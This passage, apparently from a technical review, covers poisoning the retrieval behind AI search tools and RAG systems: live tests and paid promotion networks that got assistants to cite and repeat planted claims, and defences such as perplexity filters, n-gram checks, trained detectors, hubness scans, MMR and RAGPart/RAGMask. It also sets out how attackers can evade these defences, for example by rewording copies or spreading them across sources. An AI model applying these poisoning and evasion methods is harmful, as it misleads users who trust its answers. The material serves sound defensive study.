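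Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, ran a larger test on ten live AI search tools. They asked each tool 120 questions and recorded which sites it cited. They then chose nine sites that the tools cited often and that ordinary accounts could post to, and published three articles on each. One article was about an invented concept called the Cactus Gravity Protocol, one gave an opinion on whether AI would replace junior programmers within five years, and one was about an invented keyboard.

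Each article contained made-up names, phrases or numbers so the researchers could recognise its content in an answer. They asked every tool five questions per topic each day for a week. The percentages below count only answers from the day a tool first cited one of the posts on that topic.

| Topic | Tools that cited a post | Answers citing a post (%) | Answers repeating a planted detail (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
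| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9 | 32.2 |
| Opinion | 3 of 10 | 18.8 | 3.5 |
| Invented keyboard | 3 of 10 | 36.4 | 4.7 |

These rates exclude the tools that never cited a post and, for the other tools, the days before they first cited one. Over the whole week, 17.5% of 1,004 answers cited a post and 7.5% repeated a planted detail. If the answers were split evenly between topics, about 39% of those on the invented concept cited a post, compared with 5% on the opinion and 9% on the keyboard.

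Citing a post and using its content were clearly separate steps. On the invented concept, Perplexity cited a post in 13 of 35 answers but never repeated a planted detail, while Doubao, ByteDance's assistant, repeated one in 23 of 35. Counting repeated details may miss some influence, because a model can adopt an article's general view without repeating its made-up numbers.

### Why queries with few competing pages are easiest to win

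In the earlier kettle example, a planted passage had to score above 0.74 to enter the top three. If the attacker invents a concept that nobody else has written about, other passages can only be loosely related to it, so the third-best might score 0.40. A planted passage that scores 0.60 would then rank first for the invented concept, even though it would miss the top three for the kettle question. Three such passages would fill the top three.

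The lack of competing passages also affects how the model answers. On a contested question, other passages may contradict the payload or offer better-supported alternatives. When the planted passages are the only ones on the subject, the model has to rely on them or decline to answer.

A query about an invented subject isn't always easy to win. Nobody else had written about the invented keyboard, but the researchers' questions were about recommendations, comparisons and purchase decisions, and many genuine pages help people choose a keyboard. The planted articles therefore probably faced much stronger competition than those about the Cactus Gravity Protocol. Existing discussion about junior programmers would have had the same effect. This is an inference, because the subject, the type of question and the amount of competition all changed together.

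The easiest queries to win often have little commercial value. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that Google's data showed a flat line for searches on Germain's topic, hot-dog-eating journalists. A claim about them reaches almost nobody unless someone tells people to search for it. The more valuable queries are specific enough to have few good answers but are still ones that customers ask, such as which kettle is quietest in a particular size and price range.

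An attacker can avoid competing for rank by adding text, such as a comment, to a page that already ranks well, as in the simulation by Zhang and colleagues. This also lets the attacker target questions that many pages compete to answer, but the attacker needs a suitable page and has to keep the added text from being deleted.

### Where the posts appear and how many there are

Where a page is published can matter more than how many copies exist. For five little-known travel destinations, Liu, Hong and colleagues published one article on a site that the tools cited often and a matching one on a site they rarely cited. The article on the often-cited site appeared in answers first every time. At best, the other sites needed 20 posts to appear at all, and 40 posts on a self-hosted blog received no citations within a week.

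These results concern which site the retriever and the tool's source selection favour. The articles in each pair were matched, so keyword density, vector similarity and chunk boundaries don't explain the results. The scoring formulas in earlier sections therefore describe only part of what a live search engine does.

More copies on a favoured site may still help. Search Engine Journal's *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* describes a test of six invented subjects, each with between 1 and 20 posts on the Chinese site Sohu. Total citations across the ten tools rose from 24 for the subject with one post to 128 for the subject with 20. ChatGPT cited none of the posts. The researchers call the increase an association because the subject changed along with the number of posts.

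### Generative engine optimisation

Website owners call both the legitimate and illegitimate versions of this practice generative engine optimisation (GEO). Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues coined the term in *GEO: Generative Engine Optimization* (2024). They had a language model answer questions from pages already among the top search results, rewrote one of the pages in various ways, and measured how prominently the answer used it. Adding quotations, statistics or citations made the page more prominent in the answer, while keyword stuffing helped little or not at all.

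The experiment measured only what the model did with pages it had already received, so it did not test whether keyword stuffing helps a page get retrieved. The finding is still often repeated as proof that keyword stuffing no longer works.

Later work found that rules of thumb are a poor guide even for influencing the model. *E-GEO* (2025) matched 13,746 long shopping questions with Amazon listings and used five AI engines to test fifteen hand-written strategies for rewriting the listings. A simple automatic method for improving the rewriting instructions beat all fifteen by a substantial margin. Because the benchmark supplies the listings, it provides little evidence of whether a search engine would find them on the open web.

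*Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* (2026) tested this by rewriting product pages for 80 brands with five strategies, publishing them online, and letting AI engines rank them under their own retrieval conditions. Part of the average gain survived, but most of the gains for individual brands did not. A company that pays for rewriting because it works on average may therefore see no benefit.

### A commercial network in operation

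Liu, Hong and colleagues also bought a GEO package for $14. Within 28 minutes, the vendor had published 13 posts about a fabricated research topic, and within an hour, Doubao had cited one of them and repeated a planted detail. This was a single test on a topic with no competition, so it shows that such services can work but not how often they do.

In *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured one vendor's network on a much larger scale. They ordered two articles about a fictitious company, traced the accounts that published them, and searched for other accounts promoting the same clients. On three Chinese platforms, they found 1,985 accounts with 466,357 articles that appeared to be paid promotion. They inferred this from titles and posting patterns, and a human annotator agreed with the labels on 89% of 153 sampled articles.

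The articles use methods like those studied in the laboratory. Many are ranked lists with a buyer's question in the title and the client in first place. In 2026, half of the list titles on the network's main Bilibili accounts repeated the query's keyword, and 51% included the year. Among the list pages that assistants cited, 42% of the network's pages named a brand again in the closing paragraph, compared with 16% of unrelated pages. The network also repeats content across pages, and about 14% of the promotional titles the researchers compared had a near-identical match on another account.

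In October 2026, the researchers asked nine assistants the kinds of questions these articles target. Of the 1,580 cited pages they could retrieve for nine product and service categories, 4.5% came from accounts in the network. Including apparent copies on other sites raised this to 7.2%. Pages that named the client made up 20%, but some of these were genuine coverage. The first two figures are probably too low because the search for accounts was incomplete.

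The platform again made a large difference. Assistants cited 21% of the Baijiahao accounts that promoted the clients in these questions, but only 1% of such accounts on Bilibili. Baidu owns Baijiahao, and Baidu's assistant, Wenxin, relied on the platform most.

In a second set of questions, which tested whether answers named the clients, 52% did, while 68% named the leading brand in the same category. The difference was not statistically significant when the researchers allowed for the small number of questions. The 52% doesn't measure the network's effect, because some clients also have independent coverage and nobody knows how often the assistants would have named them without the network.

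In the first set of questions, answers named the client in 59% of cases when at least one cited page did, and in 15% otherwise. This is some evidence that retrieval matters, but a well-known brand is more likely to appear both on cited pages and in the model's training data, so the whole gap can't be attributed to the promotional articles.

Across 14 clients, those that published more articles were not named more often; the correlation was slightly negative and not significant. All 14 already had sustained campaigns, so this comparison couldn't show the effect of publishing a first article, though the result was the same in a separate test of 40 clients at four levels of output. The client's category mattered much more. Answers named the client at least 79% of the time in five categories, including exam preparation, and at most 17% of the time in four, including cat food. Tang and colleagues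 found that a dominant leading brand did not explain the difference. They did not report how many honest pages competed in each category, which would directly test the explanation above.

One campaign shows how a claim repeated across many pages can end up in an AI assistant's answer. Starting in June 2024, 188 accounts published 1,185 articles naming a bicycle brand, and many ranked it as the "king" above four "queens". When asked to rank road-bike brands, Wenxin repeated this hierarchy in two of three answers. Of the 98 references behind its answers, 51 had the brand or the hierarchy in their titles. A reader who checked several sources would have seen them seem to agree, though they belonged to the same campaign.

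### What Google prohibits

Google defines search spam as techniques for deceiving users or manipulating its systems into featuring content prominently. On May 15, 2026, it added "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search" to the definition. According to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026), the change applied existing rules to AI answers and introduced no new ones.

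The policy describes keyword stuffing as filling a page with keywords or numbers to manipulate rankings. Its examples include blocks of city names and phrases repeated until they sound unnatural. Sites that break the rules may rank lower or disappear from the results.

Google's rules do not name semantic stuffing or chunk-level redundancy. The closest rule, on scaled content abuse, prohibits generating many pages of little value to users mainly to manipulate rankings. This would cover a site with hundreds of near-identical pages about the Ostrel kettle, but it applies much less clearly to a single manual that names the kettle in every section. The keyword-stuffing rule would also be hard to apply to a fluent page with one false claim, although the general ban on manipulating AI answers could cover it.

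The policy covers only Google Search, so it does not bind ChatGPT or Baidu's assistant. Germain's test and the experiments by Liu, Hong and colleagues don't show how well Google enforces the new wording, since the experiments took place in March and April, before the change in May. Tang and colleagues took their measurements in October, after the change. Pages from the network or apparent copies still made up 3% of the cited pages they could retrieve from AI Overviews and 5% from AI Mode, Google's conversational search. Without a measurement from before May, these figures can't show whether the clarification reduced the problem.

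## Can stuffed text be detected before it is indexed?

Some stuffed text can be detected before it is indexed. Simple tests catch crude repetition and gibberish, but they miss reworded copies and fluent stuffed text. Trained detectors do well on the kinds of manipulation they were trained on and often badly on others. Because planted documents are rare, even a fairly accurate detector can flag far more legitimate documents than planted ones.

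A check before indexing runs once per document and adds no delay to answers. But the operator doesn't yet know which queries a document will compete for, so a detector has to work from the text, its vector or a sample of likely queries.

### Removing text that readers can't see

Operators can filter out hidden text without judging whether it is stuffed, by rendering each page as a browser would and indexing only what appears on screen. This removes white text on a white background, text too small to read, and comments and meta tags in the page's code.

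In *Detecting Spam Web Pages through Content Analysis*, Ntoulas, Najork and colleagues (2006) found that spam was more common among pages where visible words, rather than invisible material, made up a larger share of the total size. This share was about 10% for the median page. It was higher for many spam pages because they existed only for search engines and had little layout code.

Stripping hidden text can also remove legitimate content, such as image descriptions for blind readers and the answers that many FAQ pages hide until someone clicks on the question. An operator can exempt these kinds of text, but a stuffer can then use the same exemptions. The stuffer can also make the text visible, which is less of a drawback when an assistant reads the page and few users open it.

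### Compression and word counts

Ntoulas and colleagues tested many signs of spam on 17,168 English pages from a 2004 crawl by Microsoft's search engine. They read every page and labelled 13.8% as spam.

The study's best single test was compression. A program such as GZIP replaces a repeated stretch of text with a short reference to its first occurrence, so repetitive pages shrink more. The median page had a compression ratio (original size divided by compressed size) of 2.1, and 70% of sampled pages with a ratio of at least 4.0 were spam. But few pages were that repetitive, and the test alone found only 27.9% of the spam.

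Compression is a poor test for chunk-level redundancy. Suppose a 2,000-token page about the Ostrel contains ten copies of a 40-token passage, and ordinary text has a compression ratio of 2.1. The compressor stores one copy and replaces the other nine with references, which leaves 1,640 tokens to compress. If the references take up almost no space, the ratio rises only to about 2.6. Repeated copies would have to make up nearly half of the page to bring the ratio to 4.0.

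Word-frequency tests check for unnatural vocabulary. On the median page, the 200 most common English words made up 38% of the text. A list such as "quiet kettle, electric kettle, Ostrel" contains hardly any of them, and pages with a low share were more likely to be spam. A spammer could defeat this test by repeating "the", so Ntoulas and colleagues also counted how many of the 500 most common words each page used. Pages that used at least three quarters of them were unusually likely to be spam.

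Combining these and other signs in a trained classifier worked much better than using any one of them. The best version found 86.2% of the spam and wrongly flagged 199 of 14,804 non-spam pages, or 1.3%. These figures are for spam from 2004, much of which was repeated or randomly assembled words. They are weak evidence of how well a classifier would detect a short passage that includes each query word once, which is enough to do well in BM25.

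### Repeated word sequences

Search engines also look for near-duplicates by comparing overlapping word sequences. With five-word sequences, the first covers words 1 to 5, the second words 2 to 6, and so on. The Jaccard similarity of two texts is the number of distinct sequences they share, divided by the number of distinct sequences that appear in either.

Suppose an operator treats two chunks as duplicates if their similarity is at least 0.8. Two 200-token chunks of the Ostrel page share one 40-token passage and nothing else. Counting each token as a word, each chunk has 196 five-word sequences, of which 36 lie within the shared passage. The similarity is therefore

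36 / (196 + 196 − 36) = 36/356 ≈ 0.10.

This is far below the threshold of 0.8, which the two chunks would reach only if they shared an unbroken run of 179 tokens. Near-duplicate detection between chunks therefore catches copied pages but misses a short message repeated within different text.

Counting repeated sequences within the document finds the same copy immediately. In the two chunks, 36 consecutive sequences each occur twice, which is rare in ordinary prose. On the page with ten copies, 324 of the 1,996 sequences (16%) repeat an earlier one. The system should count repeats across the whole document before splitting it into chunks, because a chunk boundary can split a copy.

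This test weakens quickly when the copies are reworded. The table shows how many sequences of a 40-word passage still appear in a second copy, assuming the replacement words occur nowhere else.

| Change to the second copy | Five-word sequences repeated | Three-word sequences repeated |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 38 |
| One word in the middle replaced | 31 | 35 |
| Every fifth word replaced | 0 | 16 |

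Replacing only eight words removes every repeated five-word sequence. More of the repeated three-word sequences survive, but honest writers also often repeat phrases such as "one of the". If a language model rewrites the whole passage, hardly any repeated sequences of either length may remain.

Comparing vectors could catch some of these rewordings. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source tool that scans a vector index, partly by grouping items with nearly identical vectors. But the vector of a 200-token chunk also reflects the 160 tokens outside the reworded passage, which might be about price in one chunk and descaling in another. Comparing single sentences would avoid this problem, but two legitimate sentences about kettle noise can also have similar vectors.

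Honest boilerplate causes false alarms in all these tests. A kettle manual that repeats a 40-token safety warning at the start of ten sections gets the same 16% as the stuffed page. Menus, cookie notices and legal disclaimers also repeat. Operators can ignore text that appears on many pages of a site, but a stuffer could then avoid detection by repeating a claim across a site. Removing the extra copies is safer than rejecting the document, though readers may need the safety warning in the chunks that lose it.

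### Perplexity and gibberish

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of n tokens, it is

perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n),

where each p is the probability the model gave to a token after reading the ones before it. If every token had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. If every token had a probability of 1/5,000, the perplexity is 5,000.

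Passages optimised token by token have high perplexity because each token tends to be improbable given the tokens before it, so a perplexity filter can catch them. The filter mostly misses fluent prose, such as SilentRetrieval's fitted passages, where the words are probable.

A payload can also hide a short piece of gibberish by lowering the text's average perplexity. Suppose ten optimised tokens have a probability of 1/5,000 each, and the payload's 40 tokens have a probability of 1/20 each. The perplexity of the whole text is about 60. In a 200-token chunk, with the same ten tokens and 190 ordinary ones at 1/20, it falls to about 26. *Semantic Chameleon* (Thornton, 2026) gives typical GPT-2 perplexities of 20 to 40 for web text and 50 to 80 for technical documentation. A filter that scores whole texts would therefore treat both as normal. Scoring ten tokens at a time would reveal the gibberish,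 but it would also flag more part numbers, addresses and code.

Repetition lowers perplexity because a language model easily predicts a second copy of a passage it has already read, so a filter that rejects only high-perplexity text lets verbatim copies through. Ntoulas and colleagues measured how common each page's three-word sequences were and found spam at both extremes. Very common sequences were a sign of repetition, and very rare ones were a sign of random words. A filter that also rejected very low perplexity could catch some repetition, but it would also flag legitimate boilerplate.

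In a broader test, perplexity filtering never lowered an attack's success rate by more than two percentage points. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, ran 13 attacks on Natural Questions with and without the filter. Some attacks aimed at a chosen wrong answer and others at making the model refuse to answer. The success rate fell from 62% to 60% for PoisonedRAG with a copied question, and from 51% to 50% for an attack using the gradient search of Su and colleagues.

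The second result is surprising because that search produces unnatural text. The fluent payload may have diluted the unnatural part, or the threshold may have been high enough to let most gibberish through. A filter for vectors of unusual length did no better, but the system ranked by cosine similarity, which ignores length, so a long vector would not have helped an attacker.

### Detectors trained on examples

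A trained detector learns from examples of honest and manipulated text instead of using a fixed rule. In *Defense of Adversarial Ranking Attack in Text Retrieval*, Chen, He and colleagues (2023) tested how well such detectors work on new attacks. They altered MS MARCO passages by swapping words for synonyms, adding trigger words at the start, or inserting a generated sentence that connected the passage to a query. They kept only the changes that raised a passage's rank with a reranker.

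The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of a detector based on the language model RoBERTa. Half of the test passages were altered, so guessing would score 50%.

| Altered passages used in training | Synonyms | Trigger words | Connecting sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 99.8 | 50.1 | 49.9 |
| Trigger words | 55.6 | 99.9 | 50.0 |
| Connecting sentences | 49.7 | 54.6 | 96.9 |
| All three | 99.0 | 99.2 | 96.1 |

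The detector was almost perfect on the kinds of attack in its training data and little better than chance on the others. It seems to have learned the traces of each method rather than a general sign of manipulation. An operator who trains on published attacks can therefore expect much worse results against a new one.

Detectors that had never seen the altered passages were less accurate but more consistent. With thresholds tuned on all three kinds of alteration, a grammar checker was right 73.1% of the time and a perplexity filter 61.4%. The grammar checker was about 80% accurate on synonyms and trigger words but only 58.7% accurate on connecting sentences, which contained fewer errors because a language model wrote them. A detector based on word frequencies did better on connecting sentences (69.8%) than on synonyms (48.9%), probably because the sentences added query words.

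Chen, He and colleagues then measured how the detectors affected search results. For each query, up to three altered passages competed with about 1,000 that BM25 had found, and the system discarded every passage the detector flagged. They scored the results by MRR@10, which averages a score over all queries: 1 if the first relevant passage ranks first, 1/2 if it ranks second, and so on down to tenth place.

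| Detector | MRR@10 |
|---|---|
| No attack | 0.392 |
| Attack, no detector | 0.360 |
| Word-frequency detector | 0.122 |
| Perplexity filter | 0.273 |
| Grammar checker | 0.304 |
| RoBERTa, trained on all three attacks | 0.384 |

All three untrained detectors made the results worse than the attack did. The perplexity filter discarded about a quarter of the unaltered passages and lost 0.31 relevant passages per query on average. With its threshold raised until it stopped harming the results, it caught only 1.2% of the altered passages. The trained detector recovered most of the loss, but its training data included every kind of attack in the test.

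Giving the detector the query made it more accurate overall, but MRR@10 fell to 0.345, lower than with no detector. Altered passages resemble relevant ones, so the detector began to flag relevant passages as manipulated. Also, only the version without the query can be run before indexing.

### Classifiers outside their training domain

Tamber and Lin trained two classifiers to detect the pasted queries, keywords and unrelated sentences described earlier. Both used ModernBERT, a newer model of the same general type as RoBERTa, and were trained on altered MS MARCO passages. The only difference was that the sentences inserted into the passages were random MS MARCO sentences for one classifier and hateful sentences written by a language model for the other.

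The table shows the percentage of ordinary passages that each classifier wrongly flagged and the percentage of passages with inserted random sentences that it missed.

| Collection | Honest flagged, random-trained | Honest flagged, hate-trained | Insertions missed, random-trained | Insertions missed, hate-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DL19 (MS MARCO) | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 26.3 |
| CLIMATE-FEVER | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 18.2 |
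| SciFact | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 12.2 |
| FiQA | 3.2 | 12.6 | 0.8 | 12.9 |
| TREC-COVID | 1.4 | 1.2 | 8.9 | 23.7 |

The classifier trained on random sentences did well on most collections, including some about subjects far from its training data. The main exception was TREC-COVID, where the classifier missed 8.9% of random sentences and 12.7% of hateful ones, compared with about 1% to 2% elsewhere.

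Training on hateful sentences made the other classifier better at finding them but worse at finding random ones. It also became worse at finding pasted queries, even though both classifiers had the same training for that task. It missed 11.6% of them on SciFact and 10.2% on CLIMATE-FEVER, while the first classifier missed at most 0.5% on either. Changing one part of the training data can therefore make a detector worse at other tasks.

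FiQA's passages come from online discussions of finance, and Tamber and Lin suggest that the second classifier mistook their coarse language for inserted hate. At a rate of 12.6%, it wrongly flagged more than 7,000 of the collection's 57,638 passages. An operator who tested only on MS MARCO would have expected about 400 false alarms.

These tests favour the classifiers in one respect, because the inserted sentences were unrelated to the passage and nobody rewrote them to fit. Inserted text that matches the passage in style and subject, such as a false claim in an otherwise good kettle guide, gives a classifier much less evidence.

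Tamber and Lin's other defence, the stricter GPT-4o prompt described earlier, can't screen documents before indexing in its current form, because GPT-4o needs a query to grade each passage against. An operator could instead ask a language model whether every sentence in a document belongs there. This would take at least one call per document, and Tamber and Lin did not test it.

### Outliers in the vector space

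Some detectors examine a document's vector instead of its wording. The simplest averages all the vectors in the collection and flags documents far from that average. This may find text about an unrelated subject, but a stuffed passage is written to have a vector close to those of ordinary questions, as legitimate answers do. A planted page about quiet kettles would probably not stand out in a collection of kettle reviews.

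Thornton's exploratory results fit this reasoning. He planted documents about bypassing security measures in two collections and scored each detector by F1, which combines the share of planted documents found with the share of alarms that were correct. The maximum is 1. The detector based on distance from the average scored 0.182 in a collection of Wikipedia articles and 0.014 in a forum about computer security, where the planted documents' subject was normal.

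A retrieval-based test did better, scoring 0.632 and 0.171. It compares how often a document appears for sensitive questions with how often it appears for harmless ones. At a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, it found 66.7% of planted documents on Wikipedia and 16.7% in the forum. Multiplying that rate by the size of each collection gives fewer than ten false alarms per full scan. Thornton describes this as a daily figure, which would be true only if the operator scanned everything every day.

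These results are weak evidence because the tests used few attacks and some figures conflict. For the security forum, the best F1 for a detector of rare words is 0.010, yet the same detector supposedly found two thirds of the planted documents with 68 false alarms, which would give an F1 of at least 0.05.

### Passages that appear for unusually many queries

A passage written to win many different searches may be detectable because it becomes a hub, an item that appears in too many results. The tool by Habler and colleagues runs thousands of sample queries and counts how often each item reaches the top 20, giving more weight to higher ranks. It then compares each count with the median, because a few extreme hubs would distort the mean. The tool also checks whether an item appears for unrelated subjects, since a good kettle guide should appear mainly for questions about kettles.

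They tested it on two image collections and FiQA, each with about 5,000 items. On each image collection, the ten highest-scoring items included nine of the ten planted hubs, and the top 20 included all ten. On FiQA, the top five were the five planted hubs.

The researchers optimised the planted vectors directly, without generating them from text. Real text can't always produce the ideal vector, so hubs made from text may be less extreme and harder to find.

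Hubs aimed at one subject were harder to find. When the tool scanned ten of them alongside 15 harmless hubs that appeared for all kinds of queries, none of the targeted hubs ranked in its top ten. Restricting the sample queries to the targeted subject raised the detection rate to 100%. An operator therefore has to scan subject by subject or guess which subjects an attacker would choose.

Planted hubs can also be harder to detect when there are many of them, because they change what counts as normal. With the basic count alone, the chance that a planted item on FiQA scored above an honest one was 100% when planted items made up at most 2% of the collection, 95% when they made up 10%, and 80% when they made up 30%.

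To measure false alarms, Habler and colleagues scanned a million ordinary MS MARCO passages. None scored above 10, while planted hubs in earlier tests scored 13 to 17. This is a very good result, but nobody planted hubs among the million passages, so the comparison holds only if a hub would score as highly there as it did among 5,000 items.

The number of queries also limits a large scan. If the tool used the same 10,000 sample queries as in the smaller tests, its top-20 lists had 200,000 places, so at least 800,000 of the million passages can't have appeared in any list. A page aimed at a few questions about kettles would probably be among them unless the sample included such questions. The method is also poorly suited to detecting PoisonedRAG's planted texts, each of which targets a single question.

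The tool scans an existing index, but the same idea could work before text is indexed. An operator could store a set of sample queries with the score of the k-th best passage for each. A new chunk would enter the top k for every query where it beat that score, so the operator could count its likely appearances before adding it. Adding up the counts for all of a document's chunks would also expose a page that spreads its appearances across many chunks. Habler and colleagues list detection during indexing as future work. A high count would justify reading the page but wouldn't prove stuffing, because a legitimate encyclopedia article could also appear for many queries.

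### What a 1% false-alarm rate means

Suppose a collection of a million documents contains 100 planted ones. A detector finds 90% of the planted documents and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. These rates are invented, but the 1% false-positive rate is close to what the best classifiers above achieved on familiar text.

The detector finds 90 planted documents but also flags 9,999 legitimate ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. Deleting everything flagged would remove 111 legitimate documents for every planted one. Checking each flag for a minute would take 168 hours, or about four weeks of full-time work.

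| False-alarm rate | Honest documents flagged | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8.3% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 47% |

Published accuracy can hide this problem because test collections contain so many altered documents. Ntoulas and colleagues used a collection in which 13.8% of pages were spam, and 91.1% of the pages their best classifier flagged were spam. With the same error rates but only 100 spam pages in a million, about 0.6% of the flagged pages would be spam.

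Checking chunks instead of documents can flag more unstuffed documents by mistake. If each document has ten chunks, each chunk has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, and one alarm flags the whole document, then 9.6% of unstuffed documents are flagged, or about 96,000 in this collection.

Requiring two detectors to agree reduces false alarms. If each had the rates above and their errors were independent, both would flag about 100 honest documents and 81 planted ones. But a perplexity filter and a grammar checker are likely to make mistakes on the same clumsy writing, so the real gain would be smaller.

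An operator can also run the detector only on the documents most likely to be planted. Suppose all 100 planted documents are among 20,000 that outside users submitted. The detector with a 1% false-positive rate then flags 199 legitimate documents and 90 planted ones, so 31% of its alarms are correct. One person could review all 289 flagged documents in about five hours, but the ten planted documents that the detector misses would still enter the index.

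## How can ranking be changed so that stuffing pays less?

Screening before indexing misses some stuffed documents, so operators can also change how the system ranks what is already in the index. Some changes stop one document or publisher from taking several of the top k places. Others lower the score of text that matches a question only because of a few added words.

Most of these changes also affect passages that aren't stuffed. In their survey, Liu and colleagues call a retriever robust if an attack changes the quality of its top k results by no more than a chosen amount. A retriever that returned random passages could meet that definition, so evaluating a defence also requires measuring how well the retriever works without an attack.

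### Limiting how many places one source can take

The simplest measure against chunk-level redundancy is to cap how many places one source can take. In the earlier example, an Ostrel page with five chunks took three of the five places. With a cap of one chunk per source, it takes only one place, and the honest chunks at 0.74 and 0.71 return to the top five.

An operator who caps the number of results per source has to decide what counts as a source. A cap per page doesn't stop a site with a hundred near-identical pages from filling the results, while a cap per site treats everyone who posts on Reddit as one source. A cap can also hide part of a good answer, as when a company's only manual for a machine covers a fault in three sections and a cap of one returns only one of them.

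Maximal marginal relevance (MMR), which Carbonell and Goldstein introduced in 1998, reduces repetition without using any record of the source. The system picks passages one at a time, each time choosing the passage with the highest value of

λ × relevance − (1 − λ) × similarity to the most similar passage already chosen.

The operator sets λ between 0 and 1, and a lower value penalises repetition more. The relevance and similarity terms can use different measures. Suppose relevance is a reranker's score from 0 to 1, similarity is the cosine similarity between passages, and λ is 0.7. An Ostrel chunk has already taken first place. A second Ostrel chunk has a relevance of 0.90 and a similarity of 0.95 to the first, so it scores 0.63 − 0.285, or 0.345. A chunk from an unstuffed document, with a relevance of 0.80 and a similarity of 0.40, scores 0.56 − 0.12, or 0.44, and takes second place. If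 λ were 0.9, the second Ostrel chunk would take second place instead, scoring 0.715 against 0.68.

An attacker can evade both measures by spreading reworded copies over many sources. A cap of one page per site allows five pages on five sites. The promotional network that Tang and colleagues traced had nearly 2,000 accounts, so a cap per account would hardly have limited it. MMR compares passages regardless of source, so the copies must also differ from one another. One page might discuss sleeping babies and another thin walls before both make the same claim. In the example, the second Ostrel chunk would take second place if its similarity to the first fell below about 0.63.

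MMR can also remove useful agreement and disagreement. Two independent reviews that found a kettle quiet will have similar vectors, so MMR may drop the second. A passage calling the Ostrel loud may also have a similar vector to one calling it quiet, because both discuss the same property of the same kettle. If MMR selects the false claim first, it may leave out the correction.

### Combining lexical and dense rankings

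Hybrid search puts passages optimised against an embedding model at a disadvantage, because they rarely rank high in lexical search. Under reciprocal-rank fusion, a passage that ranks first in one list and is missing from the other scores 1/61 (0.0164), while one that ranks fifth in both scores 2/65 (0.0308). Even a passage ranked 61st in both lists would outscore the one that ranks first in a single list.

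The protection depends on how much the dense and lexical lists overlap. Suppose each list holds 20 passages and only two appear in both. An optimised passage at the top of the dense list then ties for third place with the passage at the top of the lexical list, and both enter the top five. If five or more unoptimised passages appear in both lists, the optimised passage misses the top five.

A passage that copies the query can rank first in both lists, because the copied words raise both its lexical score and its vector similarity. Its fused score is then 2/61, or 0.0328, the highest possible total. This would explain why copied queries did so well against hybrid search in the tests by Sung and colleagues. An attacker with an optimised passage can also add the query's words to it, although they may reduce its score with the embedding model. Qian's tests showed that fluent text on the right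 subject also loses little under fusion.

Operators can also change how a dense retriever compares vectors. In their benchmark of poisoning attacks, Zhang and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more often with the dot product than with cosine similarity, especially when the attacker had the retriever's weights and could exploit vector length.

### Averaging fragments and deleting suspicious words

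*RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess et al., 2025) proposes two defences that change the retriever's scores without modifying the language model. Both target documents that reach the top k only because of added text.

RAGPart relies on the observation that fragments of an ordinary document tend to have vectors similar to the whole document's. In its main version, it works as follows:

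1. The system cuts each document into five fragments and computes a vector for each.
2. It averages the vectors of every possible group of three fragments, which gives ten vectors per document.
3. It runs ten searches, each using one of the ten groups from every document.
4. It returns the k documents that appear in the most lists.

Suppose two of a document's five fragments contain text added to attract the query. Nine of the ten groups of three include at least one of these fragments, but only three groups include both. If averaging one such fragment with two ordinary ones dilutes it enough, the document reaches the top k in only three searches and probably loses the vote. If three fragments contain the added text, seven groups include at least two of them, and the document may win.

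RAGPart should therefore be weak against chunk-level redundancy, where every fragment contains the message. In tests by Pathmanathan and colleagues, it mostly stopped an attack that scattered one set of optimised tokens through a document. But scattering leaves only a few of those tokens in each fragment, whereas repetition puts the complete set in every one.

RAGMask first retrieves more than k documents. It then hides a few neighbouring tokens at a time in each document and recalculates the document's similarity to the query. If hiding the tokens lowers the similarity by more than a set threshold, RAGMask deletes them. It then ranks the documents again without the deleted tokens and returns the top k.

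Pathmanathan and colleagues tested both defences with four embedding models. For each of 512 questions, they added text to three irrelevant documents to make the retriever return them. The table shows average results on Natural Questions, in percent. The first four rows give the retrieval rate of the altered documents. The last row shows how often the retriever returned at least one relevant document when there was no attack.

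| Test | No defence | RAGPart | RAGMask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied question | 70.5 | 1.3 | 6.3 |
| Document reworded to match the question | 80.3 | 5.3 | 6.8 |
| Optimised tokens in one place | 44.0 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| Optimised tokens scattered | 40.3 | 3.3 | 5.5 |
| Relevant document found, no attack | 74.0 | 49.3 | 60.8 |

Both defences stopped nearly all the attacks, including fluent rewording. By comparison, paraphrasing the documents with a large language model before retrieval worked against optimised tokens but not against copied questions or fluent rewording.

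RAGPart reduced the number of successful normal searches by a third, and with ANCE, one of the four models, the success rate fell from 55% to 18%. According to the paper's abstract, the defences preserve utility, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

RAGMask probably loses honest documents because their scores also depend on the words that match the question. Deleting "quietest kettle" from a truthful review lowers its score, just as it does for a stuffed page.

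RAGMask also used shorter masks for the last row of the table than in the attack tests, so the figures in the column don't all come from the same configuration. A separate test on FiQA used one configuration to measure both retrieval and attack success, against documents reworded to match the question. Without a defence, the retriever found a relevant document for 74% of questions, and the attack succeeded for 95%.

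| Drop in similarity that triggers deletion | Mask length in tokens | Relevant document found (%) | Attack succeeded (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 66 | 7 |
| 0.05 | 10 | 73 | 28 |
| 0.05 | 25 | 71 | 9 |
| 0.10 | 10 | 74 | 49 |
| 0.50 | 10 | 74 | 57 |

The third row is the best compromise, with a loss of only three percentage points in normal search. In the last row, the defence should have deleted almost nothing, because hiding ten tokens should rarely lower a similarity by 0.5. Yet the attack's success rate still fell from 95% to 57%, so something other than deleting words seems to have contributed.

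The defences also need different amounts of computing. RAGPart stores and searches ten vectors per document instead of one, but it computes the fragment vectors in advance. RAGMask runs the embedding model during the search. With 20 candidates of 200 tokens each and ten-token masks, it needs 400 runs per query, though many can run in parallel.

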